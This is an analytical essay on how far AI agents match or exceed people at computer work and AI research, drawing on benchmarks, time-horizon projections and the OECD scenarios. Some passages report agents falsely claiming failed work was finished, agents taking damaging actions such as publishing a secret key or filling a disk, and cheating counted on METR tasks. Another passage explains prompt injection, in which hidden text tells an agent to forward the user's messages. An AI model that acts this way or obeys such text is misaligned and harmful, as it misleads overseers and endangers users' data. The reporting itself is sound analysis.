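*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) used Perplexity's own data to study the company's agent, Computer. It matched 10,000 pairs of sessions that began with nearly identical requests, one to Computer and the other to Perplexity's search product. Computer worked by itself for an average of 26 minutes, compared with 33 seconds for Search. The study estimates that the same task would take a person 269 minutes with Search and 36 minutes with Computer.

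The 33 seconds and 26 minutes are measurements, but the saving depends on an estimate of how long people would have taken to do the rest by hand. The study varied those estimates and reached the same conclusion. A more serious weakness is that it judged quality by users' reactions. Users expressed clear dissatisfaction after 1.3% of requests to Computer and 2.9% of requests to Search, but these rates leave out errors that users didn't notice, such as a wrong figure.

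Software development, where agents have spread furthest, shows how savings on a task can shrink before they reach customers. The same paper describes a study of more than 100,000 developers by Demirer and colleagues, in which autonomous agents raised coding activity by 180%. The number of releases rose by only 30%, probably because people still had to review, test and approve the code. In a 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, though those tools were far weaker than today's.

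*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) describes other problems that 31 people without technical training had when using Operator and Manus. Most completed the deliberately simple tasks, but they misjudged what the agents could do, got too many messages from them, and had to trust them with little evidence that they were trustworthy. The agents also had a poor sense of their own limits. Both products are now old, so the failure rates matter less than the observation that a capable agent can still be hard to delegate to.

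### What parity needs besides high scores

**Reliability.** Small errors compound over a long job, so it would help if the agent knew when it had failed. Artificial Analysis looked at 400 finished attempts that had lost points, and in 349 of them the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. People also hand in work with mistakes they haven't noticed, so a comparison with them needs the same figure for human work. Most of the lost points that Artificial Analysis traced came from misreading the screen. Running the job again was of limited help, because for four of the models 29% to 54% of the lost points were on items they got wrong every time.

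Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim that it has finished.

In the *OSWorld 2.0* study, the models spent less than 7% of their effort on detecting and repairing mistakes. Some of the damage would have been hard to repair anyway. One agent published a project with a secret access key still in it, and deleting the key later would not take it back from anyone who had already copied it. Another agent saw that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk.

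**Unfamiliar software.** Models are trained on a great deal of text about Excel and Word, but an insurer's claims system may have only a few hundred users and no public manual. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that agents do well mainly by working around interfaces, and will struggle where they have to use one. *OSWorld 2.0* gives this some support, reporting that GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work through code, files and direct connections to software, and did worse when a constraint appeared only on the screen.

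The December results weaken the argument, because the agents in that test had only the screen. But they don't show how agents cope with software that is new to them, and they don't cover the disturbances in AgentHijack, which *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) describes as a set of nine, including pop-ups and changes in screen resolution. A fair test of parity would use companies' own systems and give the agent a few weeks of practice, as a new employee would get.

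A web page or an email can contain malicious instructions addressed to the agent, such as an order to forward the user's messages to a stranger. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because the model receives the user's instructions and the text of the page or email as one stream of input, and can't always tell them apart.

Suppose an agent sees two such attacks a day and obeys one in 10,000. A single agent would obey an attack about once in 5,000 days, but a bank with 5,000 agents would average one a day. Real attacks could be worse, because an attacker can try different wordings on his own copy of the model until one works and then use it on everybody else's, whereas a fraudulent email doesn't fool everyone who receives it.

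Developers have made progress against prompt injection. Anthropic named resistance to it as the largest safety gain in Claude Opus 5, and reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a test by the security company Gray Swan. Judging parity also requires knowing how often office workers obey comparable messages.

On *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt and completed 20.6% of the jobs, or roughly $350 per completed job. Simular Sai cost $15.70 per attempt and completed 28.3%, or about $56 per completed job. A person would take 1.6 hours, which would cost an employer $64 at $40 an hour. Simular's agent is already slightly cheaper, but only if the employer can tell which jobs were completed without spending anything on checking. If checking each attempt takes ten minutes, the agent's cost rises to about $79 per completed job.

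A model's price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per token as Opus 5.5, but Franzen reports that the two scored nearly the same on one programming test at the settings Anthropic compared, with Fable costing $6.72 per task and Opus $12.82.

Agents have also become faster. *cua-speedrun* (2026) cites a 2025 study which found that agents took longer than people on the original OSWorld tasks. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on part of OSWorld 2.0, down from 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. People take a median of 96 minutes per task on the full set.

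### How much of this future has arrived

Agents already largely match people on short, well-specified tasks in common office software. The best agents outscore the students tested on OSWorld by a wide margin and lose almost no points in Excel, Word or PowerPoint. On GDPval, they often produce work that experts prefer to another professional's, if someone has defined the task and gathered the material.

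Agents are still some way from meeting the full definition of parity. Two people completed each OSWorld 2.0 job to confirm that it was possible, so practitioners would presumably complete far more than 44% of them. An agent that completes only 44% is very unlikely to be qualified in 95 categories of work. Hong's trial supports this conclusion, since none of the six leading models tested met a research organisation's standard for an employee. Completion rates rose quickly this year, so the remaining gap may close soon in work where a program can check the result. There is too little evidence to say whether it will also close soon for in-house software and work full of unstated requirements.

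In some occupations, agents are already widely used even though they do not yet match people at using computers. Programmers delegate much of their work to them. According to research that *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* summarises, experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it run with full autonomy in more than 40% of sessions. Tests and reviewers still catch many of the mistakes, and most companies in the Australian consultations used agents only for work that somebody could check.

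Over about thirteen weeks, requests to Perplexity's Computer totaled 84 times the first week's number. With no growth, the total would have been 13 times that number, so average weekly use was about six and a half times its starting level. That is rapid growth for a new product, but it doesn't show how widespread use is, including what share of office workers use agents or how many would let one submit an expense report without checking the report first.

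## The scenario in which agents surpass people in every dimension

Superhuman breadth requires one agent that can do nearly all computer work and outscores 99% of practitioners in each of the seven non-physical dimensions. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. In the same month, METR reported that none of the evaluations it had asked models to design were useful. An agent with both results would not meet this definition. People who expect superhuman breadth soon usually think that AI will speed up AI research, which will then remove such weaknesses.

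### Why one weakness is enough

Hobbs and colleagues describe a scenario called Forgetful AI, in which AI becomes much better at creativity, vision and judging its own reasoning, but still can't durably learn anything that wasn't in its training data. Such an agent might draft a better contract than any lawyer in the firm, yet need a reminder every week of which clauses the client refuses to sign. They expect poor memory to also hold back social interaction, which depends on remembering people, and advanced problem solving, which depends on remembering context. One missing ability could therefore keep an agent below the human baseline in several dimensions.

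Developers can sometimes work around an agent's weakness, for instance by having it keep notes. If the notes let the agent outscore 99% of people on tests of learning, it passes on that dimension.

Lazar's phrase "every dimension" presumably includes physical work, where the experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted expected slower progress. Even in the superintelligence variant of the OECD's scenarios, AI only matches people at physical work. The scenario as defined here leaves out physical tests, so it could happen even if robots were still clumsy. Clumsy robots would limit its effects, though, because agents that can't build a power station themselves would have to persuade or pay people to do it.

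The requirement is harder to meet if the abilities improve independently than if they improve together, so two people who agree about each ability can still disagree widely about superhuman breadth. Suppose that each of the seven abilities has an 80% chance of passing the human baseline by 2030. If they are independent, the chance that all seven pass is $0.8^7$, or 21%. If one underlying improvement drives them all, the chance is close to 80%.

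### The argument that AI will remove its own weaknesses

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known detailed version of this scenario. It describes a fictional company that trains AI to be good at AI research, uses it to build better AI researchers, and ends up with systems that surpass all humans at all tasks. The argument behind such stories is that agents speed up AI research, that faster research removes the weaknesses that keep agents below people, and that gains in fields like mathematics and programming carry over to fields like negotiation. If gains don't carry over, researchers have to fix the weaknesses one at a time.

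Kokotajlo and colleagues express the speed-up as a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company improves its algorithms as much in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. They attribute about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, a multiplier of $m$ speeds up progress overall by a factor of

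$$\frac{1 + m}{2}$$

so a multiplier of 1.5 makes overall progress only 25% faster, and it takes a multiplier of 3 to double it.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is based on about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believe help from AI explains much of the change. If AI help explained all of it, algorithmic progress would have become about three times as fast.

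Outsiders can't check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic has proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that developers report how much of their research AI performs and how they allocate computing power. Such figures from several companies over several years would be more convincing than one redacted assessment.

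The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, at which agents were already strong. It is fairly good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but it doesn't show that the extra research is removing agents' weaknesses.

### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models design experiments and interpret the results, because writing code faster is of limited use to a researcher who tests the wrong ideas. They wrote eight AI research tasks, on topics such as selecting training data, and recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The person or model being tested only described experiments in words. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computing on one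 H100, a chip widely used for AI, and 120 hours in total.

The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best expert on a task needs 40 hours of computing to reach some score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Among the 20 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

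These results don't show superhuman skill in the sense used here. The best of about three experts per task would on average be at about the 75th percentile of such experts, well short of the 99th. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The speed at which models reach an expert's result has improved much faster than their ability to exceed it.

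The experts were still better at telling whether a result was real. The strongest first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the experts never had to work without scores, so they might have done worse too. Real research often lacks a clean score, though, and it also requires choosing a problem worth solving, which TasteVal doesn't test.

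Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having a model classify 540 of the models' submissions and about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts. None contained a component that was missing from the existing literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned a known method and 8% modified one. Forty hours on one chip is little time to invent anything, so this is only weak evidence that models are less inventive than experts.

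In *AI 2027*, the fictional company's AI matches a 25th-percentile company scientist at research taste in January 2027. Opus 5.5 is already better than that at designing experiments, although research taste in the story also includes deciding what to study.

### What the mathematical results show about breadth

The Riemann hypothesis says that certain points where a function called the Riemann zeta function equals zero all lie on one line. Their positions determine how regularly prime numbers occur. AI went from a partial result to a full proof in about three months:

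- In August 2026, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the problem. The model raised the share of zeros proved to lie on the line from about 42% to more than 66%.
- In October an OpenAI model proved that no zeros lie in the outer quarter of the strip where they might have been. Until then, mathematicians had excluded only a narrowing sliver.
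- On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a complete proof that he had produced with Claude.

Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled it within about a day, and several independent checking programs accepted it.

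OpenAI's October result was part of a much larger release. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. OpenAI presented 63% of these results as full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems attempted. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing used at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. By contrast, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge's proof took months of expert guidance, so it is better evidence of what an expert can do with an agent than of what an agent can do alone.

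The results do show more breadth than earlier superhuman systems had. Lazar recalls that superhuman AI in mid-2022 mostly meant programs that could beat anyone at chess or Go but couldn't learn another game without playing it millions of times. OpenAI's model solved problems in most areas of mathematics. Gusev and Bernal Neira used ordinary coding agents, which produced new work on subjects as different as optimisation and thermodynamics.

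However, all of this work is theoretical, and a program can check the answers to much of it. In another area, the agents could only propose laboratory experiments, which somebody still has to carry out. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the intelligence behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields, so AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. No mathematical result can rule that out, because proving theorems involves almost no negotiation and few interruptions from other people.

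It is also unclear how much the proofs depended on new ideas. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect its proof to require a new kind of mathematics or an unforeseen connection between fields. Alpöge's proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, but nobody understands it well enough yet to say what is new in it. The October result looks more like a combination, as Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

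The speed of these results is a reason to distrust confident lists of the tasks that will be hardest for AI. Williams reports that Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis would come in 2050. If a leading mathematician could be so wrong about mathematics, other people's intuitions about negotiation or management are probably no more reliable.

### Weaknesses that faster research may not remove

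Hobbs and colleagues list continual learning, social interaction, physical tasks and generalising to new problems among the areas where people still outperform AI. They based the list on information up to October 2025, so it is weak evidence about agents now. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a failure shows only what one model couldn't do on one date, and that later models have repeatedly overcome such limits within months. Some evidence about judgment is newer, including METR's trial of AI-designed evaluations and TasteVal, in which models accepted improvements that might have been noise. Evidence about learning on the job and physical work is older, so claims that agents still lag there should be more tentative.

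Faster research will probably help most with weaknesses that researchers can measure quickly. For example, they can test whether an agent learns on the job by simulating a month of office work in a few hours, then change the training and try again. *AI 2027* imagines a company that addresses this weakness by updating its model every day with new training. Testing a robot takes longer because it has to move real objects in real time. Testing whether an agent can predict which research programme will succeed may take years, however fast the agent runs.

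Training also makes it easier for agents to surpass people in some fields than in others. A model trained only to imitate human writing is unlikely to become much better than the best human writers. Reinforcement learning can improve it further, but only on tasks where its results can be scored. Agents could therefore be far ahead of people at mathematics and programming but only equal to them at managing a team, which falls short of superhuman breadth.

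### Chips and experiments as bottlenecks

Even a researcher who thinks instantly has to wait for experiments to finish. Suppose experiments take 40% of the time in an AI research project, and thinking and programming take the other 60%. Agents that did the thinking and programming instantly would make the project only 2.5 times as fast. Developers could run more experiments at once, but only if they had more chips and electricity. Other fields have slower bottlenecks, such as clinical trials.

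The main reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. If agents also needed only $1/2.3$ as much experiment time, as Opus 5.5 did on TasteVal, the same project would go almost six times as fast. Agents may also need fewer experiments if they think more. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, they estimated that it became 38% more efficient at 53% greater cost, although the confidence interval included zero improvement.

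This reply assumes that skill at small experiments carries over to large ones. TasteVal's tasks need one chip, and scoring a result usually takes less than ten minutes. The experiments that matter most to a leading developer can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, which leaves far fewer chances to learn from mistakes.

AI progress would sustain itself if each improvement sped up research enough to produce the next one without more chips. The economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues estimated in 2026 that this would require research effort to rise by about 17% for each point on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, and that the actual figure was about 9%. They left out improvements in the choice of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn added these and found that progress would sustain itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, provided AI runs the entire laboratory.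 If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of the range, and nowhere in the range once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

The argument for superhuman breadth is partly circular because it depends on full automation. Agents can't run a whole laboratory until they can choose worthwhile problems and judge messy results, but these are among the abilities that faster research is supposed to give them. In the meantime, people can supply the missing judgment, so research can still speed up, but how fast people work will limit the gains.

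Research also gets harder as the easier discoveries run out, which Kokotajlo and colleagues accept. In their example, AI that made algorithmic progress 100 times as fast would get through five to ten years of ordinary research in a few weeks, then run into the same limits that people would eventually have reached. Faster research would reach those limits sooner, but it doesn't determine whether they lie above human level in every dimension.

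### Whether anyone can project this future

Early in his essay, Lazar counts this future among those within the technological horizon. He returns to it with more doubt at the end, where he discusses "transformative AI", meaning AI that rapidly and radically changes nearly every sector of society and whose abilities are unprecedented and hard to anticipate in detail. One of his examples is autonomous agents more capable than people in every dimension where a comparison is possible. Transformative AI and superhuman breadth need not occur together, however. Parity alone could transform the economy if employers adopted agents quickly, and a superhuman agent that never left the laboratory might change little.

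There is a good case that we cannot yet usefully predict what such AI would do. Lazar compares predicting the results of unlimited scientific progress to predicting what would happen if someone asked a genie for infinite wishes. Speculation constrained only by logic and the laws of nature is unlikely to support any particular action, and people might do better to wait for evidence.

Lazar nevertheless suspects that transformative AI is within the horizon, though he acknowledges that reasonable experts disagree. In his view, that depends on whether it will arise from systems like today's and whether the rest of the world will still look roughly as it does now, and he expects both. He thinks its architecture will resemble existing models' at least as much as R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, resembles GPT-2, and he considers society fairly stable on a large scale. As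 with less capable agents, he expects today's leading companies to build it, so people can influence it in advance.

The comparison with GPT-2 partly weakens Lazar's argument. OpenAI introduced GPT-2 in 2019, and people who understood it thoroughly still didn't foresee most of what reasoning models could do six years later. Researchers who know an architecture can see where they might intervene, but they can't tell from it what abilities to expect. Lazar's point about the companies is stronger, because OpenAI and Anthropic were already among the leaders when he wrote, and their models produced this year's main mathematical results.

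Faster progress both supports and weakens his assumption about society. If AI research speeds up sharply, superhuman agents will arrive in a world that still looks much like the present one, but that world will change sooner. Analysts might therefore make reasonable projections for the first year after such agents appear but have very little basis for projecting the tenth. Kokotajlo and colleagues similarly consider their own story much less grounded once AI's effects on AI research begin to compound.

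### Projecting it anyway

Lazar's most cautious suggestion is to examine what AI companies say they want to build. For example, a company might promise superintelligence that is safe and does what its developers intend, but have no plan for democratic control. The company could keep that promise and still leave citizens with no say over how they live. Analysts can point this out without predicting the system's abilities.

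They can also look for assumptions in existing institutions that superhuman agents would make false. Lazar notes that moral and political theories assume people are roughly equal in ability, vulnerable to one another and dependent on one another. Agents that can copy and merge themselves don't fit those theories or many ordinary rules, such as a limit of one application per applicant.

This approach suits superhuman breadth particularly well because much of the analysis requires only the definition. If an agent outscores 99% of practitioners in every non-physical dimension, people can no longer rely on an ordinary reviewer to catch its mistakes. Checking by programs is a partial solution. In an early example, the Riemann proof, nobody understood all 17 million lines, but people could trust the result because programs had checked them. A hospital that received an equally opaque treatment plan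 would have no such program, and would have to run a trial, trust the agent or do without the plan.

The most ambitious approach is to work out what a society with transformative AI would be like. Lazar thinks explaining step by step how AI would change today's society is more defensible than imagining the result a decade later. He also thinks that in this scenario, assuming society stays fixed is riskier than allowing it to change.

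A projection for a drug regulator might begin with companies submitting applications written by superhuman agents. The regulator's scientists would struggle to evaluate the applications and would probably turn to agents for help. After that, the projection depends on politics. A legislature might slow approvals until people could follow the reasoning, or it might let the agents approve the drugs, and the agents' abilities alone aren't enough to predict which it would choose.

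## Putting numbers on each scenario and checking them

To put a number on a scenario, an analyst can take a measurement, assume how fast it will grow and calculate its value on a given date. Hobbs and colleagues did this for each of the OECD's four scenarios and published enough of their inputs for a reader to repeat the calculations and see which assumptions matter most. Such numbers can go out of date quickly. By METR's estimates at the time, an agent had passed the figure for Progress Stalls about two months before the OECD published that figure in February 2026.

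### The OECD's sums for software

Hobbs and colleagues start from GPT-5's 50% time horizon of 137 minutes on METR's software tasks. (They write 217 minutes in one place, probably a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes.) METR had found that horizons double about every seven months. That pace holds in Progress Continues, while in Progress Stalls horizons double only once more. Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before in Progress Slows and 10% less time in Progress Accelerates.

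If the first doubling takes $d$ months and each later one takes $r$ times as long as the one before, then $n$ doublings take

$$T = d\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}) = d\,\frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$$

months. Solving for $n$ gives the number of doublings that fit into a given time:

$$n = \frac{\ln\left(1 - (1-r)\,T/d\right)}{\ln r}$$

Hobbs and colleagues don't state a starting date, but their figure of 24 days for Progress Continues requires eight doublings, which take 56 months. Counting back from mid-2030 gives the start of November 2025, just after their cut-off for new information. With $T = 56$ and $d = 7$, the results are as follows.

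| Scenario | Doublings by mid-2030 | Calculated time horizon | OECD's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 1 | 4.6 hours | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | 4.7 | 58 hours | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | 8 | 585 hours | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | 15.3 | about 91,000 hours | more than 1 month |

In the Progress Slows scenario, for example, the first four doublings take 7, 9.1, 11.8 and 15.4 months. That leaves about 13 months for the fifth, which would take 20. The OECD's figures match the calculated ones if Hobbs and colleagues rounded down.

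However, they match only if a day has 24 hours. Hobbs and colleagues define a month as 43,830 minutes, which is 30.4 days of 24 hours, but METR's horizons measure the time people spend working. At 40 hours a week, 585 hours is more than three months of work, and the "2 days" in Progress Slows is nearly a week and a half. A reader who read the 24 days as eight-hour working days would underestimate the projection by a factor of three.

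The dates also depend on what counts as a month. At a steady seven months per doubling, agents reach a calendar month of 730 hours in September 2030, but a working month of about 173 hours in June 2029. Published projections should therefore use hours.

### Why shrinking doubling times reach infinity

In Progress Accelerates the doublings take 7 months, 6.3 months, 5.7 months and so on. Although the list never ends, its sum does not exceed

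$$\frac{7}{1 - 0.9} = 70 \text{ months}$$

so infinitely many doublings fit in before September 2031. After $t$ months the horizon is $137 \times (1 - t/70)^{-6.6}$ minutes, which grows without limit as $t$ approaches 70.

No agent will have an infinite time horizon, so the assumption must fail before then. The thirtieth doubling would take about ten days, and METR typically needs at least a week or two to evaluate one model. Hobbs and colleagues avoid the problem by showing no horizons longer than a month, because they say the measure stops being useful there. This cutoff hides how extreme the projection is. By mid-2030, the projected horizon is about 91,000 hours, or 44 years of full-time work.

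They also call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary", and nobody has estimated it from data. They report that the scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, in 2034 if it took 3% less, and in 2037 if the doubling time didn't shrink at all, a range of ten years.

The data so far can't show whether models' time horizons are growing hyperbolically. METR compared several curves on models released up to March 2025, and steady exponential growth fitted much better than a hyperbola, the kind of curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. But growth has since sped up. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, the doubling time was 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. This could equally be the start of a hyperbola or a single switch to a faster steady pace when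 developers began to rely on reinforcement learning, and a handful of models per year isn't enough to distinguish the two.

The trend also cannot show when growth will level off. Growth towards a ceiling usually follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first. METR points out that small differences in the early data would therefore produce very different estimates of the ceiling. An argument for a slowdown has to rest on what could cause it, such as limited computing power.

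### The starting point and the growth rate

The OECD's projected horizons for computer use range from 3 minutes if progress stalls to more than a month if it continues, a much wider range than for software. The projections start from a horizon of 1.8 minutes on OSWorld, doubling about every four months. At that pace, the horizon would double 14 times by mid-2030, compared with eight times for software, so the assumption about whether growth continues makes a larger difference to the result.

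An error in the starting point changes every figure in the row by the same factor. If agents had really started at 18 minutes, each figure would be ten times larger. With steady growth, that would put agents 13 months further ahead, because a tenfold gain takes 3.3 doublings. In Progress Stalls, agents never make up the difference, so the projection depends entirely on the starting point.

The starting estimate for computer use rests on unusually weak evidence. People took a median of just under two minutes on OSWorld's tasks, so an agent that completed about half of them would get a time horizon of roughly two minutes almost automatically. The benchmark has few long tasks that would show whether the agent could do more.

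For computer use under Progress Continues, the published inputs give 20 days, but the OECD's table has more than a month. Rounding can explain this because errors in the growth rate compound. Doubling times of 3.5 and 4.4 months both round to four, but the first gives 82 days and the second 8.5. Rounding alone can't explain the web-navigation row. Its inputs, 2.5 minutes and five months, give about 4 days, or about 10 with the most favourable rounding, while the table has 14. Hobbs and colleagues may have counted from an earlier date or used a figure they didn't publish.

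For software, the choice of which years to fit matters more than the choice between some of the scenarios:

| Doubling time | Period it comes from | Horizon in mid-2030, starting from 137 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | OECD's rounded figure | 585 hours |
| 196 days | 2019 onwards | about 950 hours |
| 131 days | 2023 onwards | about 19,000 hours |

An analyst who starts with the seven months and Progress Continues would divide the result by ten by switching to Progress Slows, or multiply it by more than thirty by using the years since 2023 instead of the seven months.

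By comparison, most disputes about METR's statistics are minor. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), capping tasks at eight hours lowers the 50% horizon by 10% to 15%, and 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If horizons double every seven months, even a 47% increase equals only about four months of progress.

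A more basic objection is that a doubling may not be an equal step everywhere on the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can show which of two models is better, but not by how much. If so, benchmark scores can't show whether progress is speeding up. This problem affects METR's measure less than a percentage score, because hours mean something outside the test, but it still applies. Fithian found that software tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. If computer use is similar, the first four doublings from 1.8 minutes require little added capability, and fast progress there is a poor guide to progress on tasks longer than half an hour.

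Agents nevertheless seem to be ahead of the OECD's computer-use projection so far. At the projected pace, the horizon would reach about 17 minutes in December 2026, after thirteen months. Claude Opus 5 has already completed 44% of the jobs in OSWorld 2.0, half of which take a person more than 1.6 hours. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the two tests differ.

### Whether agents have passed the stall figure

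The Progress Stalls scenario caps the software time horizon at twice its starting level, or 274 minutes. In December 2025 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes, as quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. The 95% confidence interval ran from under 2 hours to more than 20, so this was weak evidence against the scenario. A commenter there noticed that the model had succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks that take 2 to 4 hours and about half of those that take 4 to 16. Success should fall as tasks get longer, so the reversal shows that the results for long tasks were noisy.

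A month later METR changed its tasks, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214 and its estimate for Opus 4.5 from 289 to 320. Doubling the new GPT-5 figure puts the stall ceiling at 428 minutes, or 7.1 hours, and Opus 4.5 falls short of it. So whether an agent had passed the ceiling by the end of 2025 depends on the version of the test. An analyst has to take the starting point and the later measurements from the same version. Matching version numbers may not be enough, since METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026.

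By early 2026 the version made little difference. Cotra reported about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Its confidence interval starts at 5.3 hours, which is above the original ceiling but below the revised one. In June GPT-5.6 Sol reached 11.3 hours even when METR counted every case of cheating as a failure. The software stall the OECD described has not happened.

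Opus 4.6 was also ahead of the OECD's fastest scenario, Progress Accelerates. Starting from the revised 214 minutes, that scenario reaches 12 hours in late October 2026, more than eight months after Opus 4.6 came out. Counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025 would move the date up only to July 2026. If the true figure was at the bottom of the interval, Opus 4.6 roughly matched the scenario.

One indicator, measured on tasks a program can score, rose faster than any of the four scenarios assumed. This doesn't mean that the world is in Progress Accelerates, which requires human-level ability in language, social interaction, learning and four other areas. METR's newest update, by Kinniment and colleagues, adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America, but agents remain weaker on its judgment tasks.

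Naam gives a reason for caution about software too. He converted scores from Epoch AI's index and put the best public 80% horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own internal work and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The OECD gives GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, but that figure comes from METR's tidy tasks and the 12 minutes from messier company work, so the difference does not show that agents have got worse since 2025. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted. Progress on real work could therefore still be close to a stall, but testing that requires a starting level measured on real work.

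### Restating the scenarios from today's level

The OECD's rule for a stall still makes sense if analysts apply it to current agents, so that a stall means no agent more than doubles today's best horizon by mid-2030. Today's best horizon is hard to establish because METR's suite from early 2026 gives no reliable figure above 16 hours. Sixteen hours is therefore a reasonable starting point, though probably too low. The table applies the OECD's four rules to the 43 months from December 2026 to mid-2030, once with a first doubling that takes seven months and once with a first doubling that takes four, the more recent pace.

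| Scenario | First doubling takes 7 months | First doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 32 hours | 32 hours |
| Progress Slows | 250 hours | 720 hours |
| Progress Continues | 1,130 hours | 27,600 hours |
| Progress Accelerates | 8,400 hours | infinite by April 2030 |

The right-hand column shows that some of the old rules stop working when the pace of growth changes. With steady growth, the projection reaches tasks that would take one person 13 years, and nobody knows how to build or score such a task. With accelerating growth, the results become meaningless before the projection ends.

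Dates are more useful than lengths here, because a training college or a legislature can plan around a difference of several months but would struggle to use the difference between 1,130 and 27,600 hours. An analyst can estimate when agents would reach a length that matters to an employer, such as a working month, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. With steady growth, agents reach it around the end of 2028 at the slower pace and in January 2028 at the faster one. Under Progress Slows, they reach it in October 2029 at the slower pace and July 2028 at the faster one. If the true starting level is 32 hours, they get there four to seven months sooner with steady growth and about 8 to 13 months sooner under Progress Slows.

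A stall restated in terms of software would not settle whether agents are stalling across the 100 categories of computer work in the earlier definition. Agents could be qualified to handle insurance claims even if their time horizon in software stopped at 32 hours, or unqualified even if it went far beyond that. To judge those categories, analysts would need horizons measured on office work, at the success rates practitioners achieve.

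### Two forecasts of SWE-bench Verified

A projection from a trend can fail because the condition it depends on never holds. Forecasts that give a date and a number are easier to check. Several made in early 2025 used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent receives one of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass.

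In February 2025 Govind Pimpale and three colleagues published *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They extended the trend in models' ratings on a site where users compare chatbots, then used an S-shaped curve to convert the projected ratings into benchmark scores. Unlike a straight line through past scores, the curve keeps forecasts below 100%. They first tested the method on past data from 38 models. They then predicted that at the start of 2026 the best agents would score 87% and agents with a simple, unspecialised harness would score 54%.

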